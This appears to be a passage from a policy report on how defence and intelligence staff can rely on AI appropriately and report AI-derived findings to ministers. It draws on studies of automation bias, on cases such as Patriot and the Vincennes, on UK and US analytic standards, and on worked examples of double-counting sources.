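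A **choice among options** begins with creating the options, the kind of task where combinations of people and software have done best. Planners and software should draft their lists separately, as in the task table, and then merge them. Averaging doesn't work here because options such as a naval deployment and a diplomatic protest have no meaningful midpoint. A tiebreak vote is also unsuitable when the dispute is about how much risk to accept for an ally. The software is most useful for challenging the option the staff prefer, and this should happen before they brief that option to the minister.

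## Training people to rely on AI only when warranted

Wherever people have the last word, an analyst must decide whether to accept the model's answer. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants, and algorithm aversion means relying on it less than warranted. Automation bias also includes failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. In the border crisis, an analyst who passes on a wrong vehicle count without looking at the image shows automation bias, and one who rejects a correct count because software produced it shows algorithm aversion. A course that warns staff about only one of these errors may make them more prone to the other.

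People are sometimes right to rely heavily on a machine. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from American aircraft carriers. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more safely than they can, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilots still watch the launch and remain responsible for the aircraft. Good training therefore matches people's reliance on a machine to its record on the particular task, even if that means relying on it more.

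### Patriot and the Vincennes

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at them automatically. On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew mistook a British Tornado jet for an Iraqi radar-homing missile and fired at it, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Another Patriot later shot down a US Navy F-18, and the two incidents killed three people.

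*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) puts much of the blame for Patriot's friendly-fire incidents in 2003 on how the Army had prepared its crews. Official guidance made automatic engagement the default, training consisted largely of rote drills, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. In some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed the wrong identification. Breaking Defense reports that two of Patriot's 11 launches hit allied aircraft, and that the Army had already introduced new safeguards to put people in control when one of those aircraft, an F-18, was lost. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

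The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark. The Navy's doctrine relied on people much more than the Army's did, and several qualified sailors worked to identify each contact.

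It is less certain that this was algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the crew did not seem to recognise what the system was showing, while a later paper with the same lead author describes the crew as rejecting the system's output. The difference matters to a trainer because sailors who distrust a reliable system need evidence of its record, whereas those who misread it under stress need clearer displays and more practice. Scepticism can also be dangerous when it leads people to shoot. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty, but told sailors who were short of time and had received no correct reply to assume that the contact was an enemy.

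Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) argues instead that choices about software development by procurement officials and contractors were central to both disasters, and that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the Patriot malfunction. Ding accepts that people also made errors, and Hawley's 2017 report for CNAS, a Washington think tank, likewise describes a complex mix of human and machine failures. Training cannot stop a radar from misclassifying a friendly jet, but it can improve the chance that somebody notices, provided the display gives the crew something to check and enough time to check it.

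### The West Point experiment

Accidents show that both errors happen, but not how often. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public group had also attended university and were 25 or younger. Everyone judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds, five easier and five harder.

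In each timed round, participants gave an answer and then usually received advice, which they could accept or ignore. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was right. Their main results cover AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves.

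| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the rounds counted include those in which the advice was right. The last row comes from a separate analysis of only the wrong-advice rounds, which also adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. On both measures, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

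The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues say they analysed advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals look too large for that. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, making 1,180, and AI advice appeared in about 44 per cent of rounds, which gives roughly 520. The total in the table is 516, so it probably includes rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If the advice was correct in half of the 516 rounds, the 229 "rejections" make up nearly nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. Cadets had identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in practice, so in most of these rounds they may already have been right and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. Their conclusion that aversion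 was much more common than automation bias in both groups is therefore doubtful, as is their finding that cadets were no better than the public at accepting corrections.

The experiment also cannot show that training caused the cadets' advantage, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become widely used. They argue that the gap matters little because the aircraft task needs no technical knowledge and most people still know little about AI. But the groups differed in other ways. West Point selects its students, 59 per cent of the cadets were studying science or engineering compared with 36 per cent of the public, and all the cadets knew they might one day use such systems in combat. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, and those who did may have been keener than the rest. An academy could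 test the effect of training fairly cheaply by giving a randomly chosen half of a year group a course on relying on AI, then running the aircraft task with everyone.

One hypothesis was that the pressures of battle would make soldiers more inclined to trust a faulty system (Defense One, 2026). The survey took most cadets about 12 minutes and did not put them under that kind of pressure. It also did not test whether cadets would notice a threat that the system had missed, because they always answered before receiving advice.

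### The effect of a little knowledge

The 702 members of the public came from a larger experiment in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). They combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a single score. The chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, 25 per cent for those with modest scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it, while people who know a little trust it too readily.

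These percentages count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they measure reliance, not error. The rise was steepest for familiarity, which includes having heard about AI from friends or the news. As familiarity increased, the chance of changing an answer rose from 19 to 29 per cent, then fell to 22. Few people had very high scores, and the study did not assign participants to learn about AI, so some other trait could explain the curve. Still, the curve suggests that a one-hour briefing could do harm, because a lecture on the promise of AI adds familiarity without giving people practice in catching mistakes.

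Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect practice scores. An imagery analyst who is good at recognising tanks has independent grounds for doubting the software that a general course on AI cannot provide.

More recent work suggests that people who know a lot about AI may not judge it well. An international team had 240 people use AI to solve 20 reasoning problems from the American law school admission test, then repeated and extended the study with 452 more (RealKM, 2025). Those who used AI scored about three points higher than those who did not, but overestimated their own results by about four points (Renstrom, 2026). Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that the users who knew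 most about AI were the most overconfident. This does not contradict the aircraft results, because estimating one's own score differs from deciding whether to take advice. But a ministry should not assume that its most enthusiastic AI users are the best at checking AI output.

### Faulty chatbots and short deadlines

A language model usually gives reasons with its answer, which can make a mistake more persuasive than a bare label on an aircraft. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people on what it calls cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

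In the first experiment, 238 people could consult a chatbot as much as they liked and 121 had to work alone. Shaw and Nave secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time.

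People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was faulty. They rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, compared with 65 per cent for people working alone, and their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of faulty answers grew.

Some of this trust was reasonable, because participants had no warning that the chatbot would often be wrong, and those who opened it may have been stuck. But the two rates differ worryingly little, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad, even on puzzles they could have worked out with pen and paper. In the aircraft experiment, by contrast, people rarely switched to wrong advice. This could be because they had already committed to an answer, or because the advice came without an argument.

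The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Overall accuracy with the chatbot available fell from 51.9 to 38.9 per cent, partly because an unanswered question counted as wrong. People under time pressure followed right advice 67.4 per cent of the time, down from 80.3, and wrong advice 72.3 per cent of the time, down from 74.6. These figures suggest they could no longer tell right advice from wrong, but the change could be due to chance.

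Deadlines also made the chatbot's quality matter more. Under time pressure, people who used it often got 71.3 per cent right when the chatbot was right and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong, while people who hardly used it got 34.0 per cent right. A watch officer with half a minute may therefore do better with a reliable system than without one, and much worse with a faulty one. Officers would benefit from practising fast decisions in peacetime, with both right and wrong advice, so that they learn which systems they can rely on when there is no time to check.

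### What officers say about trust

Asking officers whether they trust AI is much easier than testing how they use it. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated imaginary AI systems that differed in nine features, including purpose, precision, degree of human control, expected casualties and regulation. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. Trust was also higher for intelligence collection than for strikes, and officers preferred systems with some human control and international regulation.

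These preferences are sensible, and they suggest that senior officers do not accept AI blindly. But an officer who wants precise systems under human control may still approve a wrong recommendation. The survey could not test for this because it gave officers no right or wrong advice to follow. Its questions also described a new technology that the Army uses in a large war, which is quite different from the advice on strategy that Lushenko wants to explain. His *Trust but Verify*, published by the Modern War Institute, refers to officers' willingness to work with AI on the battlefield. A ministry can use such surveys to learn what would reassure its staff, but it needs tests of behaviour to find out whether they rely on AI too much.

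### Which remedies work

Having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's advice is a good defence against automation bias. But it can entrench a wrong first answer, so it needs to be combined with another remedy for aversion to AI advice.

Indirect evidence supports training in which instructors plant wrong answers in the system's output and see whether trainees catch them. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when their aid was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. People stop checking a system that is almost always right, and occasional errors in training might keep them checking. None of the experiments above tested this training on analysts or tracked them after they returned to work.

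If half of the answers in training are wrong, trainees may learn to distrust a system that is right 95 per cent of the time in real use. Instructors should use errors that the system has actually made, tell trainees its normal error rate, and include surprising answers that turn out to be right, so that trainees who reject every odd-looking answer also do badly. They should plant errors only in exercises or in a closed copy of the system, where no false report can reach the minister.

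The comparison of studies by Berger, Burton and colleagues provides somewhat stronger, though still indirect, support for feedback. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants received a reward for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. The combination helped, but faulty advice still lowered their accuracy. Because participants received rewards and feedback together, the result does not show how much either contributed.

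Feedback about a person's own habits is probably the most useful. An analyst who learns that they accepted eight of ten planted errors, or rejected six of ten correct warnings, knows whether to trust the system less or more. An overall score of 80 per cent would not show them this. The benefit of the more detailed feedback is an inference from evidence on feedback in general, and a ministry could test it by giving that feedback to only half of its trainees.

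Explanations alone are a weak safeguard. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave a short rationale with every wrong answer, and people still followed most of those answers. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti which found that the best designs prompt users to check the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, a link to the image with each tank marked lets an analyst check a count of 40 tanks, whereas "The model counted 40 tanks because it recognised their turrets" only offers reassurance.

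Telling people how reliable a system is can change their behaviour, but only if they pay attention to it. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Among comparable members of the public, the figures were nearly the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The description had a clearer effect in the full sample of 9,000, though mainly among people who already trusted AI.

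A reliability label can also mislead. In the aircraft experiments, the label was unrelated to whether the advice was correct, so paying more attention to it did not make people more accurate. A general "approved" label is likely to make people accept advice whether it is right or wrong. A ministry should instead display results from its own tests on the same task, such as "right on 46 of 50 vehicle counts in snow", and remove them when the supplier changes the model.

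Training goes out of date as systems change. Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 Max to help keep the aircraft stable, but did not explain the change well to pilots. American accident investigators found that pilots on three flights did not react as Boeing had assumed they would. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend formal standards for users' understanding, with new qualifications where necessary. For a ministry, this means testing staff on a new model before they use it for real work, because experience with the old one may have taught them to look for the wrong errors.

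### Keeping skills that the machine replaces

Analysts can check a machine's work only if they still know how to do that work themselves. In 2009 ice on an Air France jet over the Atlantic caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall, even though a warning was sounding. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that the number of alerts made the situation hard to understand, and that automation may also have left pilots with too little practice at flying in difficult conditions. Automation had made ordinary flights safer, but it also gave pilots fewer chances to prepare for such an emergency.

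Medicine offers similar evidence. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues on endoscopy, in which doctors look inside the body with a camera. The study found that repeated reliance on AI can make doctors worse at diagnosis when they work without it. Intelligence analysis has no comparable study yet, but the same effect is plausible there, because someone who has edited a model's drafts for two years has had little practice building an argument from raw reports.

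Military writers worry most about the loss of judgment. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026), Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's staff college, draw on Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom by exercising it. They argue that commanders who repeatedly defer to AI will become worse at seeing what matters morally in a situation, even if the AI's recommendations are good. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat make a similar case in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (2026) about a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly. Their remedies include having officers challenge the system's conclusions, keeping written records of the commander's reasoning and maintaining a way to work without AI. Both articles offer arguments rather than measurements, so whether command judgment decays, and how fast, remains unknown.

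The skills worth protecting are those that staff need to catch the system's errors, take over if it fails, or make the decisions reserved for people. For the border crisis, these include recognising vehicles in poor images, weighing a doubtful source and judging what the other side's leader intends. No institution needs to preserve every skill. Few people would miss the ability to calculate an aircraft's range by hand, for example, as long as a tested calculator is available.

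The ministry's yearly rehearsal without the system is too rare to maintain individual skills. Analysts could also work a few cases each month without AI, under a normal deadline, and colleagues could mark the results without knowing who wrote them. The ministry should collect scores before it switches on the first licence so that it can detect a decline. New recruits may never acquire the skills in the first place, so they need a longer period of unaided work at the start. The practice takes time, and managers will be tempted to cancel it in a crisis. If unaided scores stay level for a year or two, managers can reasonably reduce it.

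### Two rates that a unit can track

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat write that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when these are plainly wrong. No single range can describe every setting. The estimated rate was 8 per cent for cadets given wrong advice about aircraft and 80 per cent for people who consulted Shaw and Nave's faulty chatbot in their first experiment. A unit has to measure how often its own people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

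Suppose three units each receive 200 yes-or-no recommendations from software that is right 90 per cent of the time, and that rejecting a recommendation means choosing the opposite answer. The results might look like this.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 162 of 180 (90%) | 171 of 180 (95%) | 108 of 180 (60%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 18 of 20 (90%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
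| All advice accepted | 90% | 90% | 55% |
| Correct final answers | 164 | 182 | 126 |

Unit A rejects advice whether or not it is right, while Unit B catches more than half of the errors and is the only unit to beat the software's own 180. A manager who tracks only the overall acceptance rate would think the two units equally careful, because they have the same rate. Unit C is excellent at catching errors but has the worst results because its analysts reject so much good advice.

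When analysts record an answer before seeing the model's, the unit should calculate both rates only from cases in which the two answers differed. Otherwise the rates will mix people who refused a correction with people who did not need one, as the West Point figures appear to do. Rates calculated this way, like those in *Beyond AI advice*, will look low next to those in the table because they exclude cases in which the analyst and the model already agreed.

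Reliable systems make few mistakes, so the rate for wrong advice takes a long time to measure. With only 20 errors, Unit B's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds. The unit can pool several months of results or add planted errors from exercises. It should report exercise results separately, because people check more carefully when they expect a test. As with calibration, most of the results will come from small questions with quick answers, and these may not be a good guide to how the same analysts treat advice on an enemy leader's intentions.

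If analysts start accepting wrong advice more often, the unit needs more practice at catching errors. If they accept right advice less often, they should see the system's record and the correct warnings they rejected. A commander should not respond by ordering staff to reject a minimum share of recommendations. Unit A already rejects one in ten, and those rejections caught two errors but discarded 18 right answers.

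## Reporting AI-derived findings to ministers and commanders

Even when an analyst weighs the software's answer correctly, the report that reaches the minister can mislead. Suppose the analyst writes that, according to one source of unknown reliability, fuel lorries may have moved towards the border last week. A language model shortens this to "Fuel lorries moved towards the border last week." A private secretary then heads the minister's folder "Army moves fuel to border". The minister cannot tell from this heading that the claim is doubtful, comes from one source and is a week old.

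Long before AI, analysts had trouble conveying how strong their evidence was. The rules that British and American analysts now follow owe much to the Iraq war of 2003, when governments acted on intelligence that was much weaker than it sounded.

### Standards written after Iraq

Lord Butler reviewed the British intelligence on Iraq's weapons in 2004. As CETaS recounts, he found that several key judgments of the Joint Intelligence Committee did not properly reflect the limits of the underlying intelligence. Butler wanted assessments to separate confirmed facts from interpretation and speculation, and to tell readers how reliable the sources were. He also wanted a culture that encouraged people to challenge judgments. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in 2016, also covered the decision to go to war. It concluded that ministers must understand how strong the evidence is and debate grave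 decisions collectively.

After Butler's review, Britain created the office of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, or PHIA, to set standards for its analysts. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), an assessment should be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. To make it auditable, analysts keep a fully referenced copy that cites the main evidence for each judgment and any evidence against it.

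The American standards have a similar origin in the commissions on the attacks of 11 September 2001 and on Iraq's weapons, according to the Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard. A 2004 law required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, to make somebody responsible for the quality of finished analysis. ODNI issued its standards in 2007 and reapproved them in June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*. They form Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), whose nine rules of tradecraft cover sources, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, relevance, argument, changes of view, accuracy and the use of pictures.

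### Probability and confidence

Both countries fix the meaning of words such as "likely". The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British scale, the Probability Yardstick.

| British term | Approximate range | American term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
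| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The British and American scales for expressing probability differ slightly. A 42 per cent chance is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale and "unlikely" on the American one. Software that merges allied reports and copies these terms without their percentage ranges can change how readers understand a judgment, even though no analyst has reconsidered it.

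British analysts express probability in words because a figure such as 55 per cent would look too precise for judgments that seldom rest on quantitative data. AI makes it tempting to report numbers instead, because software can attach a score to almost anything. If a detector gives an object a score of 0.87 for being a missile launcher, the score reflects how closely the object matches what the software learned. It is a probability only if testers have shown that such scores are calibrated. The minister wants to know whether the army will attack, but even a calibrated score is only the probability that the object is a launcher.

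Analysts rate confidence separately from probability, to show how sound the basis for the probability is. They can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but have low confidence in a 50 per cent estimate for a coup in a country where they have few sources. British analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They also state what remains uncertain and, where possible, how to reduce that uncertainty.

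The American directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader may merge the two into one vague degree of belief. "We have moderate confidence that an attack is likely" breaks this rule. A language model asked to shorten a paper can easily produce such a sentence by combining two correct ones. In practice the two measures overlap, since thin evidence should lower confidence and also move the probability towards the usual rate of such events. But the confidence level still helps a minister judge how much the estimate might change as new reports arrive.

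### Where AI strains the standards

CETaS found that using AI raises a difficulty under each of the British standards. It also found that refusing to use AI could breach the standard on comprehensiveness, because analysts who cannot search all the material may miss patterns in it. The table also includes the American rules that raise further problems.

| Duty | How AI makes it harder | What the analyst can do |
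|---|---|---|
| Use all relevant information | Software tuned to familiar data keeps searching the same material | Read a random sample of what it rejected |
| Describe the sources | One output may blend reliable reports, doubtful ones and other models' output | Trace each important claim to its original |
| Separate evidence, assumption and judgment | A summary puts all three in the same confident voice | Label them before anyone shortens the text |
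| Stay objective and independent | A biased result steers collection, and the new data then seem to confirm it | Collect some material the software did not suggest |
| Answer the question asked | A badly framed prompt gets a fluent answer to something else | Compare the answer with the minister's original wording |
| Explain any change of view | A new model can change the estimate when the evidence has not changed | Run the old evidence through both versions |
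| Deliver on time | Checking by hand uses up the hours saved | Check the claims that carry the judgment first |
| Use pictures well (American rule) | A polished map looks certain | Mark age and doubt on the map itself |

Nobody has a settled method for checking whether a language model's summaries meet these rules. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of a US Air Force wing ask how to do this, and in particular how to verify that a summary can be traced to its sources.

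Fluent writing makes the problem worse. The June 2026 issue of the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* (Vol. 70, No. 2) paired two articles on AI. One, described earlier, warns of convincing but wrong hypotheses. In the other, *We Have Been Here Before*, Malphurs (2026), a member of the CIA's senior analytic staff, takes a calmer view. He had a leading AI model rewrite a 1960 article on computers in intelligence with "AI" in place of "computer", then used the model to help draft his essay. Much of the old text still made sense, including its warnings about training and reorganisation, and he concludes that many of the hardest questions concern the institution more than the machine.

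Yet Malphurs noticed the same fault in the model's prose. It made everything sound slightly more complete than it was, generalised where he needed specifics, and was "more comfortable sounding authoritative than admitting uncertainty". He found the model useful for preparing and comparing material, but weakest at deciding what mattered and what to leave out. That weakness is serious in a briefing, because writing one is mostly a matter of choosing what to leave out.

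Barnes (2026), in *Language Machines*, an essay in the journal's previous issue, argues that language models make analysts' old biases far harder to spot and far easier to spread. None of these writers measured how often fluent text misled a reader, and Malphurs describes one person's experience with one article. Their agreement still matters because they start from different views of the technology. They disagree mainly about whether careful supervision within existing practice will be enough or AI will require new tradecraft.

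A ministry could test how reliably a model keeps caveats by having it shorten 50 past assessments and counting how many statements of probability, confidence, source and date remain with their meaning unchanged. Staff should shorten the same assessments for comparison, because private secretaries drop caveats too.

### One alert counted twice

The most damaging reporting error may involve no false statement. Suppose the army attacks in 1 per cent of weeks like this one. An indicator, such as fuel moving forward, appears in 90 per cent of the weeks before an attack and in 5 per cent of the others.

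In 10,000 such weeks there would be 100 attacks, and the indicator would give a correct alert for 90 of them. It would also give a false alert in 495 of the 9,900 quiet weeks. Of the 585 alerts, only 90 would be genuine, so one alert raises the probability of attack from 1 per cent to about 15:

0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

Suppose the minister's folder contains both the satellite report of the fuel movement and an overnight digest in which a language model has summarised that report. An analyst in a hurry counts them as two sources. The alert is 18 times as common before an attack as in a quiet week (90 per cent against 5), so each independent alert multiplies the odds of an attack by 18. The odds start at 1 to 99. One alert makes them 18 to 99, which is the 15 per cent above. Wrongly counting the digest as a second alert makes them 324 to 99, or about 77 per cent. Counting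 a third document based on the same image would raise the figure to 98 per cent.

The minister should have heard that an attack was "highly unlikely" on the British scale. The double count raises the estimate to the border between "likely" and "highly likely", and the third document raises it to "almost certain". The confidence rating would probably rise too, because the judgment now seems to have several sources.

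The digest deserves no weight as evidence because the model would have summarised the report in the same words whether the alert was true or false, so its correct multiplier is 1. Many real cases fall in between. Suppose a second company also issues a satellite alert that fuel is moving, but an exercise would often set off both alerts. If the second alert follows the first in 90 per cent of genuine cases and 50 per cent of false ones, it multiplies the odds by only 1.8 and raises the probability from 15 to about 25 per cent.

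Reporting the indicator's accuracy would mislead the minister in another way. The indicator is right in about 95 per cent of all weeks, mostly because most weeks are quiet and it raises no alarm in them. A minister who reads that a "95 per cent accurate" system has raised an alarm may well conclude that an attack is 95 per cent likely. The analyst should instead report how often such alarms have proved right, along with the starting rate of attacks, which strongly affects that figure. If attacks came in 10 per cent of such weeks, one alarm would mean a 67 per cent chance of attack.

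Ministries can only guess the real rates for invasions, so they cannot do this calculation as neatly. They can still look for signs of the error, such as a probability that rises overnight when no new intelligence has arrived, or a list of footnotes that all lead back to one image.

### Citing what the software did

Analysts can prevent double counting by recording the provenance of each piece of information, meaning where it came from, how old it is and what was done to it. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* sets the general American rules on citing sources. In December 2024 ODNI updated its 2017 standard for citing public and commercial data, and Federal News Network reported that the new text covers services that use AI.

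Pangea Research explains in its guide to the updated standard that the original did not mention AI, and that analysts should now cite an AI tool much as they would describe a human source. The citation should include the version, prompt and settings for a language model, and the accuracy rate and confidence threshold for an image detector. If a company has repackaged somebody else's data, the citation should name the original owner and describe any changes. When a source that changes quickly has shaped the conclusions, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year.

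Comparing an AI system with a human source helps in judging its reliability, but if the overnight digest has its own entry in the list of sources, a reader may count it as separate evidence. A safer citation lists the origin first and then the processing. The origin might be "commercial satellite image, taken Tuesday 06:10", and only origins count as evidence. The processing might be "vehicle detector, threshold 80 per cent, right on 46 of 50 counts in snow; an analyst checked the image". Staff should also save a language model's output, since the same prompt may produce a different answer the next day.

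An opinion article of May 2026 in The Cipher Brief argues that agencies should extend their tradecraft standards to AI inputs, prompts and the reasons for choosing a model, and build the standards into the software. Recording this information automatically makes sense because analysts will not copy out prompts by hand during a crisis. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the directive that governs American intelligence agencies' use of AI, already requires a central register of models, so a footnote can point to an entry there. It also requires agencies to keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable. These records will also matter to any later inquiry.

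### What senior officials wanted to know

CETaS provides the best public evidence on how senior readers react to AI-derived intelligence. Between June 2023 and January 2024, its researchers reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an election-security exercise in which 16 senior officials from across the British government received assessments based on invented but plausible output from a machine-learning classifier.

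The officials questioned AI-derived findings much harder than they usually question other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable relying on a model nobody could interpret, and they asked for confirmation from open or secret sources that did not depend on AI. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would let an AI finding start an investigation or guide further collection, but would not take high-stakes action based on one alone.

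A minority of participants asked how developers had trained and evaluated the model and where others had used it. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, and the rest dropped out of parts of it. One participant said they knew too little about AI to feel able to decide. This is worrying because a minister who drops out of the technical discussion may still have to make the decision.

CETaS acknowledges that the officials may have behaved differently because researchers were watching. The study also had no comparison group that received the same intelligence without the AI label, so it cannot show how much of the caution was due to AI. It took place before officials had much experience with language models, and CETaS expects them to ask for less assurance as they get used to the technology. That would be welcome if tests had shown the systems to be reliable, but without such evidence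 it would be dangerous for officials to stop asking.

A report written by people may not independently corroborate an AI-derived finding, because its writers may have started from the same AI output. An official who asks for a second source may still find such a report reassuring, so staff should confirm that the second source has a separate origin, whether people or an AI wrote it.

CETaS suggests that analysts reduce the technical detail in stages. They would start with details such as error rates and the origin of the training data, summarise these as the model's accuracy and past consistency, and then combine those into one rating that informs the usual statements of probability and confidence. Senior readers have little time, so some simplification is unavoidable. But a single rating does not show whether a system tends to miss attacks or raise false alarms, which a minister needs to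 know.

### What has happened to the recommendations

The chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee and the director of GCHQ welcomed the CETaS study in a joint foreword. There is little public evidence that the government has carried out the study's six recommendations.

| Recommendation (April 2024) | Public position |
|---|---|
| PHIA guidance on describing AI-related uncertainty and on when to disclose AI | Not in the guidance published in March 2025 |
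| A plain main text, with technical detail on request | No AI-specific format published |
| A review of analysts' training needs | No result published |
| Basic briefings on AI for decision-makers | No programme announced |
| Optional expert briefings just before major decisions | No arrangement announced |
| Formal accreditation of AI systems | No scheme announced |

The UK government published its analytic standards and its guide to uncertainty eleven months after the study, and neither mentions AI. The guide's web page still showed no update in June 2026. Under the published standards, analysts should record their methods but may choose whether to mention them in the paper the minister reads. Classified guidance may go further, and training could have begun without an announcement.

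A directive on AI from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, for instance with a watermark. Staff remain accountable for the analysis and must be able to challenge and reject what the software finds. An agency can omit the notice to protect operations, security, or sources and methods, so readers cannot assume that an unmarked paper involved no AI.

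### How much AI use to disclose

One option is to disclose every use of AI. Analysts then don't have to decide which uses mattered, something they may not know. For example, a search tool can influence a judgment by leaving out a report, and the draft will show no trace of it. Full disclosure also makes it harder to hide a use that would embarrass the office.

AI now contributes to most papers. In the border crisis it may have translated intercepts, counted vehicles, summarised reports and corrected spelling. Every paper would therefore carry the same notice, and ministers would soon ignore it. CETaS warns that details of minor uses can overload readers and may lead them to give a tool more weight than other sources. Participants in its research generally agreed that most final papers need only state that AI played a part.

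A ministry that discloses only important uses of AI needs a way to decide which uses are important. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (Ellison, 2026) separates AI-facilitated outputs, which analysts could have produced themselves more slowly, from AI-generated outputs, which they could not have produced alone. Sorting messages by date is AI-facilitated, while finding a hidden pattern in millions of phone records is AI-generated. The distinction shows which results an analyst can check by repeating the work, but it works less well for deciding what to disclose. An analyst could have written an overnight digest unaided, yet an AI-written digest that omits the one conflicting report can change the whole assessment.

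A better test is whether the judgment, its probability or its confidence would change if the AI output turned out to be wrong or incomplete. If so, the paper should state what the software did and how far anyone checked it. If not, the office should record the use only in the referenced copy it keeps. For example, the minister's paper should mention an AI vehicle count that supports the main judgment, but not an AI spelling check.

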